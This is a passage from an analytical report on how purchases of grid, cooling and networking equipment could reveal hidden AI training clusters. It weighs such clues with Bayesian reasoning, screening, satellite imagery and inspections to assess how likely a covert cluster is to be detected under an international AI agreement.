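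Switchgear is also scarce, though the wait depends on the size and specification of the site. The bank CoBank found in July 2026 that some grid equipment now takes three or four years to arrive, up from less than one. The American supplier Hubbell reported that data center purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80 per cent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026).

### Gas turbines and backup generators

Most data centers take their power from the grid, but some generate it on site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual equipment as gas turbines for the main supply and rows of smaller diesel generators for emergencies.

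GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company's backlog had reached 116 gigawatts by the middle of 2026 and that it was taking reservations for 2031. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 165 megawatts, or 0.14 per cent of that backlog. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie report of six-year waits.

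Turbines have far fewer buyers than transformers. GE Vernova has about 100 customers for gas-fired generating equipment, in 25 countries, and a fifth of them are data center operators, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). An unfamiliar customer would be fairly easy to notice on such a short list. Makers often service turbines for many years after the sale, so they would also know where the machines were. But most customers aren't data center operators, and a turbine order alone doesn't show who will use the electricity.

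A secret program might generate its own power to stay out of a utility's records. RAND found that off-grid sites still need many of the same parts as sites on the grid, and that generation equipment generally comes from fewer suppliers than transmission equipment. The program might have to buy from one of three turbine makers. Piston engines would give it more suppliers to choose from. HD Hyundai Electric told Reuters that data centers generating their own power were opening a market for medium-speed marine engines, which shipbuilders also buy.

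Cummins, Caterpillar and Rolls-Royce sell backup generators to hospitals, airports and telephone companies as well as data centers. According to Mint, data centers supplied 14 per cent of Cummins India's revenue in its last financial year, up from 2 per cent seven years earlier. Cummins India does not disclose its delivery times.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 66 generators of 2.5 megawatts each to keep everything running through a blackout. A cloud company needs them because its customers expect uninterrupted service. A cluster that only trains models can save its progress every hour or so and restart when the power returns. A secret program could therefore leave out most of the generators, and an analyst should not take their absence as evidence against a cluster.

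### Chillers and cooling towers

A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools the water circulating through a building. Air-cooled chillers blow the heat away with fans, while water-cooled chillers pass it to a second water circuit, which usually runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries off the heat. The main makers include Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin. Buyers install chillers in office towers, hospitals, airports, drug factories and chip factories.

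Public figures on chiller lead times are poor. *Chiller Lead Times Now Set the Construction Calendar* (2026), an article in the lifestyle magazine *Resident*, says only that chillers and cooling towers can take many months. It adds that production lines sized for office towers and hospitals now receive orders for dozens of identical units at once. An order for 25 chillers of 1,500 tons each, enough to cool 100,000 H100s, would be too large for almost any hospital, but it could be for a district cooling plant, which supplies chilled water to many buildings and is common in Gulf cities.

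Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment that smaller clusters would need. They calculate the refrigeration tonnages below by assuming that each H100 produces about 1 kilowatt of heat.

| Cluster | Heat to remove | Usual equipment | How common it is in US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW, or 2,800 tons | Water-cooled chillers and cooling towers | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and 3% of the rest |
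| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW, or 280 tons | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings have central chillers, but these hold 19% of the floor space |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW, or 28 tons | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | 43% of buildings, with 58% of the floor space, have similar packaged units |

Cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they are most useful as a clue for the sites at the top of the table. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a row of large towers. An analyst would therefore learn more from cooling per square meter than from the size of the order. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and the 3 per cent of smaller ones that have cooling towers amount to well over 100,000. Most of those have small rooftop towers, but an order described only as "cooling tower"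 could be for any of them.

Above the 5-to-10-megawatt threshold, cooling towers are cheaper but not necessary. A program willing to pay more for electricity to preserve secrecy could cool 10 megawatts with eight 350-ton air-cooled chillers. A site beside a river or the sea could use that water instead of towers, as Google does with seawater at its data center in Hamina, Finland. Each of the 20 smaller sites described earlier, with about 6.4 megawatts of servers, would be near the bottom of the range where towers make economic sense.

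A 1-megawatt site needs only one or two air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. The cooling for 100 H100s is ordinary commercial air conditioning, so a purchase record for it would be useless as evidence of AI.

### Liquid cooling

Fans can cool a rack of H100 servers, but the newest racks give off too much heat for air cooling alone. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly nine times as much as a conventional rack. Its chips need cold plates, metal blocks with fine channels that carry coolant. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid through the racks and transfers their heat to the building's water. If each unit handles 1.3 megawatts, a cluster of 550 GB300 racks would need about 60 units.

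Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Delta make coolant distribution units. The Taiwanese companies Asia Vital Components and Auras make cold plates, and Envicool supplies liquid-cooling equipment in China. Delivery usually takes months rather than years, but there is no widely used public survey of delivery times like the one for transformers.

An order for cold plates can be almost as revealing as one for centrifuge rotors, but the operator of a hidden cluster places one only if it builds or converts servers itself. Manufacturers shape each plate to fit a particular circuit board, so an order for 40,000 plates that match the B300 has only one plausible use. New GB300 racks come with the plates already installed, because the company that assembles the servers orders them.

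Coolant distribution units are the more useful clue, because the operator may have to buy them separately. Supercomputer centers and some cryptocurrency mines also buy them, but smelters and hospitals have little reason to. A cautious buyer could avoid leaving this clue by assembling its own units from pumps, filters and plate heat exchangers, which dairies and breweries buy regularly.

Orders for liquid cooling are more useful for confirming that a site is for AI than for ruling it out. Jim reports a Bank of America estimate that liquid cooling accounts for about 30 per cent of new AI data center installations and will reach 70 per cent by 2030. Suppose that 1 per cent of other large electrical sites use it (an invented figure). An order would then be 30 times more likely from an AI site than from another large site, rising to 70 times in 2030. The lack of an order would have a likelihood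 ratio of 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.7, so today it would barely lower the chance that a site is for AI. By 2030 the ratio would fall to about 0.3. These ratios concern whether a site is for AI, not whether it is secret.

A state that chose H100s could cool them with air and buy no liquid cooling equipment. Liquid cooling can also make chiller purchases a weaker clue, because some newer systems accept warm water, which fans can cool without refrigeration in mild weather. The site then needs fewer chillers than its power supply would suggest.

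### Switches and optical transceivers

Switches pass data between servers. Nvidia, Arista and Cisco make the fast ones, and Broadcom supplies many of the chips inside them. Optical transceivers plug into the switches and servers and convert electrical signals to light and back, so that data can travel over the fiber between them. The Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink and the American company Coherent are major makers. Switches and transceivers normally take months to deliver, and shortages of lasers or switch chips can make the wait longer.

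Cloud and telephone companies also buy fast switches, but AI training needs far more network capacity per server. An H100 server with eight accelerators normally has 3,200 gigabits per second, 64 times the 50 that an ordinary server might have. The clue is therefore the number of fast ports per server, and a seller who helps design the network will usually know how many ports and servers it has.

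The network's layout is a second sign of an AI cluster. In many ordinary data centers, the upper layers of the network have less capacity than the bottom one, because the servers seldom all send data at once. Builders of AI clusters often give every layer the same capacity, as in the earlier design with 3,900 switches for 100,000 H100s. That design needs 400,000 to 600,000 transceivers, one at each end of every optical link.

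Such an order is easy to miss in customs data because the international code for network switches also covers home wireless routers. Its size would not stand out either, since it would be around 1 per cent of a year's world sales of AI networks if those sales rise in step with sales of accelerators.

Network orders are most useful when the accelerators are missing from the records. If Nvidia sold both the servers and the switches, the switch order adds little to what its server records show. But a buyer with smuggled accelerators might order switches openly, because switches have many more lawful uses than accelerators. If a company with no known accelerators ordered 3,900 fast switches, an investigator would have good reason to ask what the switches were connecting.

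If training methods that exchange less data keep improving, a program would lose less speed by buying a smaller network, and network orders would become a weaker clue.

### Cryptocurrency mines and supercomputers

A large power supply is weak evidence of an AI cluster, because cryptocurrency mines need one too. The 137 known American mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That average is nearly half of what 100,000 H100s would need, and the largest mines use up to 500 megawatts. Mines also need transformers and switchgear, and a few use liquid cooling. But each mining machine works almost independently and exchanges very little data, so an ordinary office network is enough. Mines therefore make liquid cooling a less reliable sign of an AI cluster, but they don't make fast switches less reliable.

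Some mining companies have moved openly into AI. IREN, which ordered the 50,000 B300s, began as a Bitcoin miner. If a mine orders fast switches, its owner may only be changing its business, so an investigator should first check for an announcement. A state could buy an existing mine and install accelerators there. The transformers would already be in place, and the records would show that they were bought for mining.

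Supercomputers are better evidence against the ranking. Japan's Fugaku has nearly 160,000 water-cooled processors on a fast network and draws about 30 megawatts, but it contains no accelerators. Scientists use it for weather, medicine and engineering. An analyst who saw only its power, cooling and network orders might easily mistake it for an AI cluster.

Few institutions buy machines of that size, and most announce them, so an analyst can usually rule them out by name. China, however, has stopped submitting its newest large supercomputers to the Top500, the main public ranking. Governments also use supercomputers for secret military work. El Capitan, which the United States built to simulate nuclear weapons, has more than 44,000 liquid-cooled accelerators that could also train AI models. An analyst can't use purchase records to tell such a weapons supercomputer from an AI cluster, because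 the two differ in the programs they run.

The expected ranking mostly holds, except that fast switches should rank above coolant distribution units. Cryptocurrency mines seldom need fast switches, and an H100 cluster needs them just as much whether it is cooled by air or liquid. The table lists the equipment from the strongest evidence of AI to the weakest.

| Item | Usual wait | Other buyers | What a large order suggests |
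|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates for a known accelerator | Months | Hardly any | AI servers, though usually at an assembler |
| Fast switches, many ports per server | Months | Supercomputer centers, cloud companies | AI or a supercomputer |
| Fast optical transceivers | Months | Cloud and telephone companies | AI or another large data center |
| Coolant distribution units | Months | Supercomputer centers, some mines | Densely packed computing |
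| Large chillers and cooling towers | Many months | Hospitals, offices, factories, district cooling | A large source of heat |
| Backup generators | Often undisclosed | Hospitals, airports, telephone companies | A site that cannot tolerate power cuts |
| Gas turbines | Up to six years | Utilities, oil and gas companies | A new power supply |
| Large transformers and switchgear | About two to four years | Utilities, factories, mines, railways | A large electrical load |

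### How shortages affect the evidence

A transformer order may be visible two years before the accelerators are, because transformers must be ordered early and the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A typical American data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The average transformer wait in the 2025 survey was more than 29 months, so a developer who joined the queue on the day of approval would still have no power when the building was finished.

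Not every project follows that sequence. The first phase of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running on 147 megawatts within 13 months. A developer can move that fast with equipment already reserved. A secret state program could do the same by taking transformers from the national utility's existing orders or spares, without placing a new order.

Early records also tend to contain less information about the final use. Resident reports that some developers sign agreements reserving factory slots for several future sites, and that some reserve chillers before they have full permission to build. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it agreed to sell their electricity to Microsoft. An analyst who found the order during those two years would have seen an oil company buying power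 equipment, with nothing to connect it to a data center.

The same shortages fill the records with lawful buyers. According to Dunlop, American demand for substation transformers rose 116 per cent between 2019 and 2025. If the number of secret programs did not change, their share of those orders fell by more than half. It has also become normal for buyers to order without naming a site or to pay extra to get equipment sooner, which once looked odd. Such buyers may just be in a hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime, so paying a large premium for early delivery can make commercial sense.

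EconoTimes reports that data center developers are looking for used turbines because new ones take so long to get. Buying a used turbine creates no new order at the factory, and with legitimate developers seeking them too, a covert buyer no longer needs an excuse for wanting one.

Scarcity may make it harder for front companies to buy equipment. A manufacturer with years of orders can choose its customers, and GE Vernova's finance chief attributed part of the company's higher profits to discipline in accepting orders, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). A new trading company with no site or history might have to pay a large deposit or explain its project in detail, and either would add to the seller's records. But it could avoid this by buying from a distributor or a developer with spare production slots.

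### States that make the equipment themselves

The United States imports about 80 per cent of its large power transformers, from countries including Mexico and South Korea, according to 赵 in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*. Foreign companies would therefore see most of the transformer orders for a secret American cluster, but would find it very hard to distinguish them from orders for the many clusters that aren't secret. RAND notes that in August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over threats from foreign-made grid equipment. If this leads utilities to buy from American factories instead, foreign companies will see fewer orders.

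Even a country with no advanced chip industry can make much of the power equipment. Iran has a large transformer maker, Iran Transfo, and its MAPNA group builds gas turbines. An analyst watching Iran's imports would therefore miss some power equipment purchases, but these are among the weakest clues to a secret cluster. Iran would probably still have to import the fastest switches, directly or through front companies, and those orders are more revealing.

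China can make nearly everything on the list. TBEA and China XD build large transformers, Gree and Midea build chillers, and Huawei and H3C build switches. China is weakest in large gas turbines, but a Chinese cluster could draw power from the grid instead. Its builders could therefore place all the main orders without any foreign seller seeing them.

Chinese manufacturers publish some figures, because many of them have shareholders. Jinpan, a transformer maker listed in Shanghai, reported that its new data center orders more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026, according to Jim. The company tied its growth to AI projects, particularly in North America. A total like this could include a secret domestic order without outsiders noticing, and the government could tell the company to record the sale under another heading.

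Some Chinese equipment still contains foreign parts. Chinese transceiver makers, for example, use signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. But they buy those chips in bulk and export many of the finished transceivers, so Broadcom and Marvell can't tell which chips stay in China. An inspector with access to the factories could check whether the number of chips delivered matches exports, domestic sales and stock. Huawei would be the hardest company to check this way because it makes its own accelerators, servers and switches and could move them to a hidden cluster without any outside purchase order.

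## Combining purchase clues into a judgment

An order for chillers or fast switches is rarely enough to tell whether a site is secret, so an analyst has to combine it with other clues. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst starts with the odds that a buyer belongs to a secret program and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each clue. Nobody has measured these ratios for hidden AI clusters, so the examples below use invented figures.

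### Two clues and 1,000 sites

Suppose a country has 1,000 large computing sites and exactly one is a hidden cluster. The odds that any particular site is the hidden one are 1 to 999. The company equipping one site refuses to tell a supplier who will use the goods. If 90 per cent of secret programs would refuse and 5 per cent of lawful builders do, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 18. The odds rise to 18 to 999, a probability of 1.8 per cent. The probability stays this low because about 50 lawful builders would also refuse.

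The analyst then learns that the company pays from a third country, which 80 per cent of secret programs and 4 per cent of lawful builders would do. Because this clue is 20 times as common among secret programs, the odds that the company is running one rise to 360 to 999, a probability of about 26 per cent. Anyone who accused every builder with this record would be wrong nearly three times in four.

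If the goods are instead maraging steel tubes that would suit a centrifuge, and only 20 lawful buyers place similar orders, the odds start at 1 to 20. The same refusal raises them to 18 to 20, a probability of 47 per cent, and the same payment then raises them to 18 to 1, or 95 per cent. To be equally sure about the AI site, the analyst would need evidence about 50 times stronger.

Both examples assume that a secret program exists, which the analyst usually doesn't know. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the country has one, the probability given the two clues falls to 3.5 per cent for the AI site and 63 per cent for the tube order. Evidence about the whole country, such as a gap between the chips it imported and the chips it declared, can therefore matter as much as evidence about the site.

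The analyst can also shorten the list of candidates by clearing sites that public records explain. If the records explain 950 of the 1,000 sites, and the hidden cluster is among the other 50, the same two clues give a probability of 88 per cent. Clearing the 950 sites helps as much as finding another clue with a ratio of 20. But the analyst would clear the hidden cluster by mistake if the state had put it in a site with a good public explanation, such as a former cryptocurrency mine.

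The real number of candidates is uncertain. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers are above 10 megawatts. If one of them were secret, the probability that a site showing both clues was the secret one would be 52 per cent with 335 candidates and 21 per cent with 1,325. For sites above 1 megawatt, Koopmanschap and Barten can say only that the number lies between about 1,325 and 30,000. With 30,000 candidates, that probability would be 1.2 per cent.

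### Clues that come from one front company

These calculations also assume that the two clues are independent, meaning that a lawful builder who shows one is no more likely than other lawful builders to show the other. A front company can produce both, because it won't name the end user and may pay from a third country where its owners registered it. Lawful trading companies also do both, for instance to keep a competitor from learning about a project.

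Suppose that 60 per cent of the lawful builders who refuse to name the end user also pay from a third country. Then 30 of the 50 lawful builders who refuse would show the second clue, rather than the two assumed in the earlier calculation. If 85 per cent of the secret programs that refuse also pay this way, the second clue has a ratio of 85 to 60, or about 1.4. It raises the probability from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent, whereas the analyst might have reported 26 per cent.

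| | Hidden cluster | Centrifuge tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful buyers who look similar | 999 | 20 |
| Probability before any clue | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| After the refusal | 1.8% | 47% |
| After both clues, if independent | 26% | 95% |
| After both clues, if one front company explains them | 2.5% | 56% |
| After both independent clues, if a program has only a 10% chance of existing | 3.5% | 63% |

For each new clue, the analyst should ask how often lawful buyers who show the earlier clues would also show this one. A recent registration date, an empty office and a missing website add little once the analyst knows the buyer is a trading company. A satellite image of the site adds more, because what it shows doesn't depend on how the front company operates. Likewise, if three intelligence agencies pass on the same informant's story, the analyst should count it as one report.

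### Screening many purchases and checking a few

Baker suggests that investigators can find undeclared nuclear sites efficiently by first using cheap methods that raise many false alarms, then applying costly, reliable methods to the few places that remain. He compares this to pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory tests mixed samples from many people and retests individuals only when a pool is positive.

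In the example with 1,000 sites, investigators who followed up every refusal would have about 51 sites to check and a 10 per cent chance of missing the hidden cluster. If they waited for both clues and the clues were independent, they would have about three sites to check, but the chance of missing the cluster would rise to 28 per cent. The longer list is practical if the next step is to look at satellite images, but they need the shorter one if the next step is an inspection that the state may resist.

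One informal proposal is to screen purchases much as banks screen payments for money laundering. A bank's software compares each payment with the customer's usual business and flags odd patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. Staff review the alerts and send the suspicious ones to a government office. A similar system for AI would link company registers, customs records, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. If twenty companies each ordered a few hundred servers, the system might detect that they shared a director or a delivery address and add the orders together.

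The law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, but most sellers of chillers or switches have no such duty. Banks seldom learn whether a customer they reported was guilty, so it is hard for them to tell which alerts are useful. A screen for hidden AI clusters would have the same problem, because there are hardly any confirmed cases to test it on.

A limited version could start without new laws. Krawec describes a system at the IAEA that searches the internet for nuclear keywords, collects new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and scores their relevance. Analysts, each responsible for particular countries, then confirm or discard them, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec proposes a public equivalent for AI that would include shipping information on computing hardware, and rates it highly feasible because independent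 researchers could build it without any state's consent. However, people running a secret program could also use a public database to check which of their purchases had become visible.

### How much researchers expect from purchase monitoring

Baker's list of ways to find undeclared data centers includes tracking purchases of data center equipment, satellite images, and inspections of suspect sites. He offers the list to show that inspectors could check chip declarations mostly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and says it is not a policy suggestion. He would also watch what chip factories buy, since a factory that makes more chips than it reports needs more materials than its reported output would require.

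Baker and colleagues give suppliers' records a smaller role. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect every kind of violation on its own. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They list information from data center suppliers among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too narrow to detect every kind of violation or clearly possible to evade.

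Evading a weak detection method can expose a program to a stronger one. A state might hide a data center from satellites by building it under the sea, but only a few companies have built one there, and their employees could reveal the project. The paper concedes that the state could choose an underground site or a disguised building instead, though either would probably still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary data center.

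*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers because many small sites could work as one, covert sites may be hard to find, and chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate. It also proposes monitoring data centers, but argues that chip tracking is likely to be more reliable.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect searches for hidden clusters to fail before controls on new chips do, because smaller sites are harder to find, while chip controls can work however small the clusters that matter become. They cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They think progress may be easier on chip controls, so they don't conclude that research should concentrate on searching.

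None of these papers relies on equipment purchases alone. The case for giving priority to chips is convincing for chips made after an agreement begins. It is weaker for older chips with incomplete records, because a state that hides some of them may reveal itself only when it buys the equipment to run them.

A shortfall in the chip count suggests that a secret program exists somewhere in the country, while an equipment order can lead to a particular site. In the example, the two clues gave a probability of only 3.5 per cent, assuming a 10 per cent chance that a secret program existed. If a chip count raised that chance to 70 per cent, the same clues would give about 20 per cent.

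### Confirming or clearing a lead

Suppose a trading company orders 25 large chillers for what it calls a district cooling plant. Satellite images may easily settle whether that description is true. Pipes running to nearby hotels and offices would support the company's account, while chillers beside a windowless building with no pipes leaving it would not. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in such images, counts the units and their fans, and uses a model to estimate the site's power. It then estimates the site's computing capacity and the cost of building it. An analyst could compare these estimates with the order and the buyer's declared business.

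Images work best for large sites. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classifies buildings in satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test was small, and the results assume that nobody was trying to hide the sites. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures, including from the side, but a state can refuse to let them fly over.

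Electricity records can reveal a data center in a building that looks ordinary from outside. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data center draws a large, nearly constant load. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories do too, so the analyst has to compare the load with what the building is supposed to contain. A furniture warehouse should not need 10 megawatts at three in the morning. The analyst needs the utility's cooperation to see these records.

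Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks normal may still use too much electricity. This is reasonable for a site that nobody is hiding, but a state that builds underground and runs its own generators can defeat both methods. Finding nothing with either is therefore much weaker reassurance than two independent negative results would be.

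Underground sites are harder to check, but seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from their compressors and fans. The sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a lead but can't be used to search a whole country. The operator can also dampen the vibrations. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic during training passes between chips inside the cluster, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

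An underwater site would depend on a few specialized purchases. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* identifies two especially effective ways to catch one during construction: watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels, and tracking the ships that lay power cables through the positions they broadcast by radio. If a pressure vessel order and a cable ship's stop pointed to the same coast, together they would be strong evidence, because they come from different companies and records. Once the site is running, investigators might have to rely on underwater microphones or spotting maintenance visits.

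Informants can reveal things that images and records don't show, such as who is using the building and for what. Scher and colleagues point out that a data center involves hardware vendors and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers, and that interviews can help check other intelligence. They also propose monitoring chip repair shops and informal resellers, because a buyer could gather enough chips from them for an unmonitored cluster.

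An open project has many possible informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built or supplied the data centers. A secret program could use a small, closely watched team, and may need fewer people as AI does more of the research, but it would still need people to install and repair the machines. An informant's report counts as separate evidence only if it didn't prompt the purchase search.

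These methods may still leave a dispute, because other governments can suspect an intelligence agency of forging documents or misreading images. Baker argues that an inspection gives more credible evidence. Investigators can work up to one gradually. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the state to explain, then conducting a focused investigation, then demanding more intrusive checks, and only later a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. At 26 per cent, it is easy to justify asking for an explanation but not imposing a penalty. If the request leads to a visit, inspectors have to test the servers they find, since smugglers have allegedly used dummies to pass such checks.

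The IAEA's experience suggests that clearing a state can take a long time. According to Krawec, the agency compares the state's own reports, inspectors' findings, and information from open sources or other governments. Baker notes that for 2021, even with all of these available, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. An unfinished evaluation was therefore common and not a sign of guilt.

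More checking can also create political problems. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, argues that each extra measure may reveal valuable secrets, while limits that protect those secrets leave some doubt. Opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks. Governments should decide beforehand how much evidence justifies an inspection, because they will find it harder to agree once a particular country is under suspicion.

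### The chance of catching a secret project

Nobody has a well-tested figure for the chance of detecting a covert AI project, because there are no known attempts to test one against. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site intelligence agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material, but that goal applies to declared facilities, where inspectors can count and measure, and offers little guidance on finding an undeclared building.

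Some published judgments are expressed in words rather than numbers. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a violator that spreads one training operation over many places, and concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that the operation would stay secret. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, which would mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance of detection, but MIRI may not have been using their scale. MIRI has drafted an international agreement, so it has an interest in showing that inspectors could enforce one.

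Combining detection methods can quickly raise the chance of finding a cluster if the methods fail for different reasons. If satellite images, power records and informants each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a cluster, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 per cent. If the state defeated the first two methods entirely by building underground and using its own generators, the chance would fall to 50 per cent, from informants alone.

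The chance of detection also depends on how long investigators have to look. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster in each year of searching. Over five years the chance reaches 67 per cent, but a training run might last only six months, which would give them about an 11 per cent chance. If they could start when the builder ordered transformers, two years before the run began, they would have two and a half years and a 43 per cent chance. Even ambiguous purchase records are therefore valuable, because they can lead investigators to start searching before the chips are running.

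### Errors of judgment

Even experts confuse how often a secret program produces a clue with how likely a program is once the clue appears. In a 1978 experiment, researchers described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. They asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Only 11 gave the right answer, about 2 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent. The arithmetic is almost the same for the AI site after the first clue.

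Analysts make a related error when they neglect how often lawful buyers place the same order, as most American agencies did with Iraq's aluminum tubes. To avoid it, they may need to ask a transformer engineer or a network designer who has never worked in intelligence.

Analysts who search large databases will find suspicious patterns by chance. Suppose they check 1,000 lawful sites for 20 independent clues, each of which appears at 5 per cent of lawful sites. About 75 of those sites will show three or more. If an analyst picks one of them and multiplies the large likelihood ratios for the clues it shows, but ignores the clues it lacks, an innocent owner will look guilty. It is safer to choose the clues before searching and to count the missing ones too.

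A missing clue is weak evidence if the analyst had little chance of seeing it. Suppose 90 per cent of secret programs and 5 per cent of lawful builders buy fast switches through a trading company, but the analyst's records cover only 30 per cent of sales. The records would then show such a purchase for 27 per cent of secret programs and 1.5 per cent of lawful builders. They would show none for 73 per cent of secret programs and 98.5 per cent of lawful builders, a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, so finding none lowers suspicion only slightly.

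Likelihood ratios taken from past cases can also mislead, because those cases include only people who got caught. Shell companies with no staff may be common in court records partly because they are easy to investigate. A government with more time and money could buy through an engineering firm with employees, premises and years of honest trade. Once investigators publish a clue, only careless buyers will keep producing it.

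An obvious explanation for a purchase can cause as much trouble as a false alarm. Western agencies, for example, wrongly assumed that all of Khan's purchases were for Pakistan. An analyst who has matched an order of switches to a known data center should still check whether the data center needs that many.
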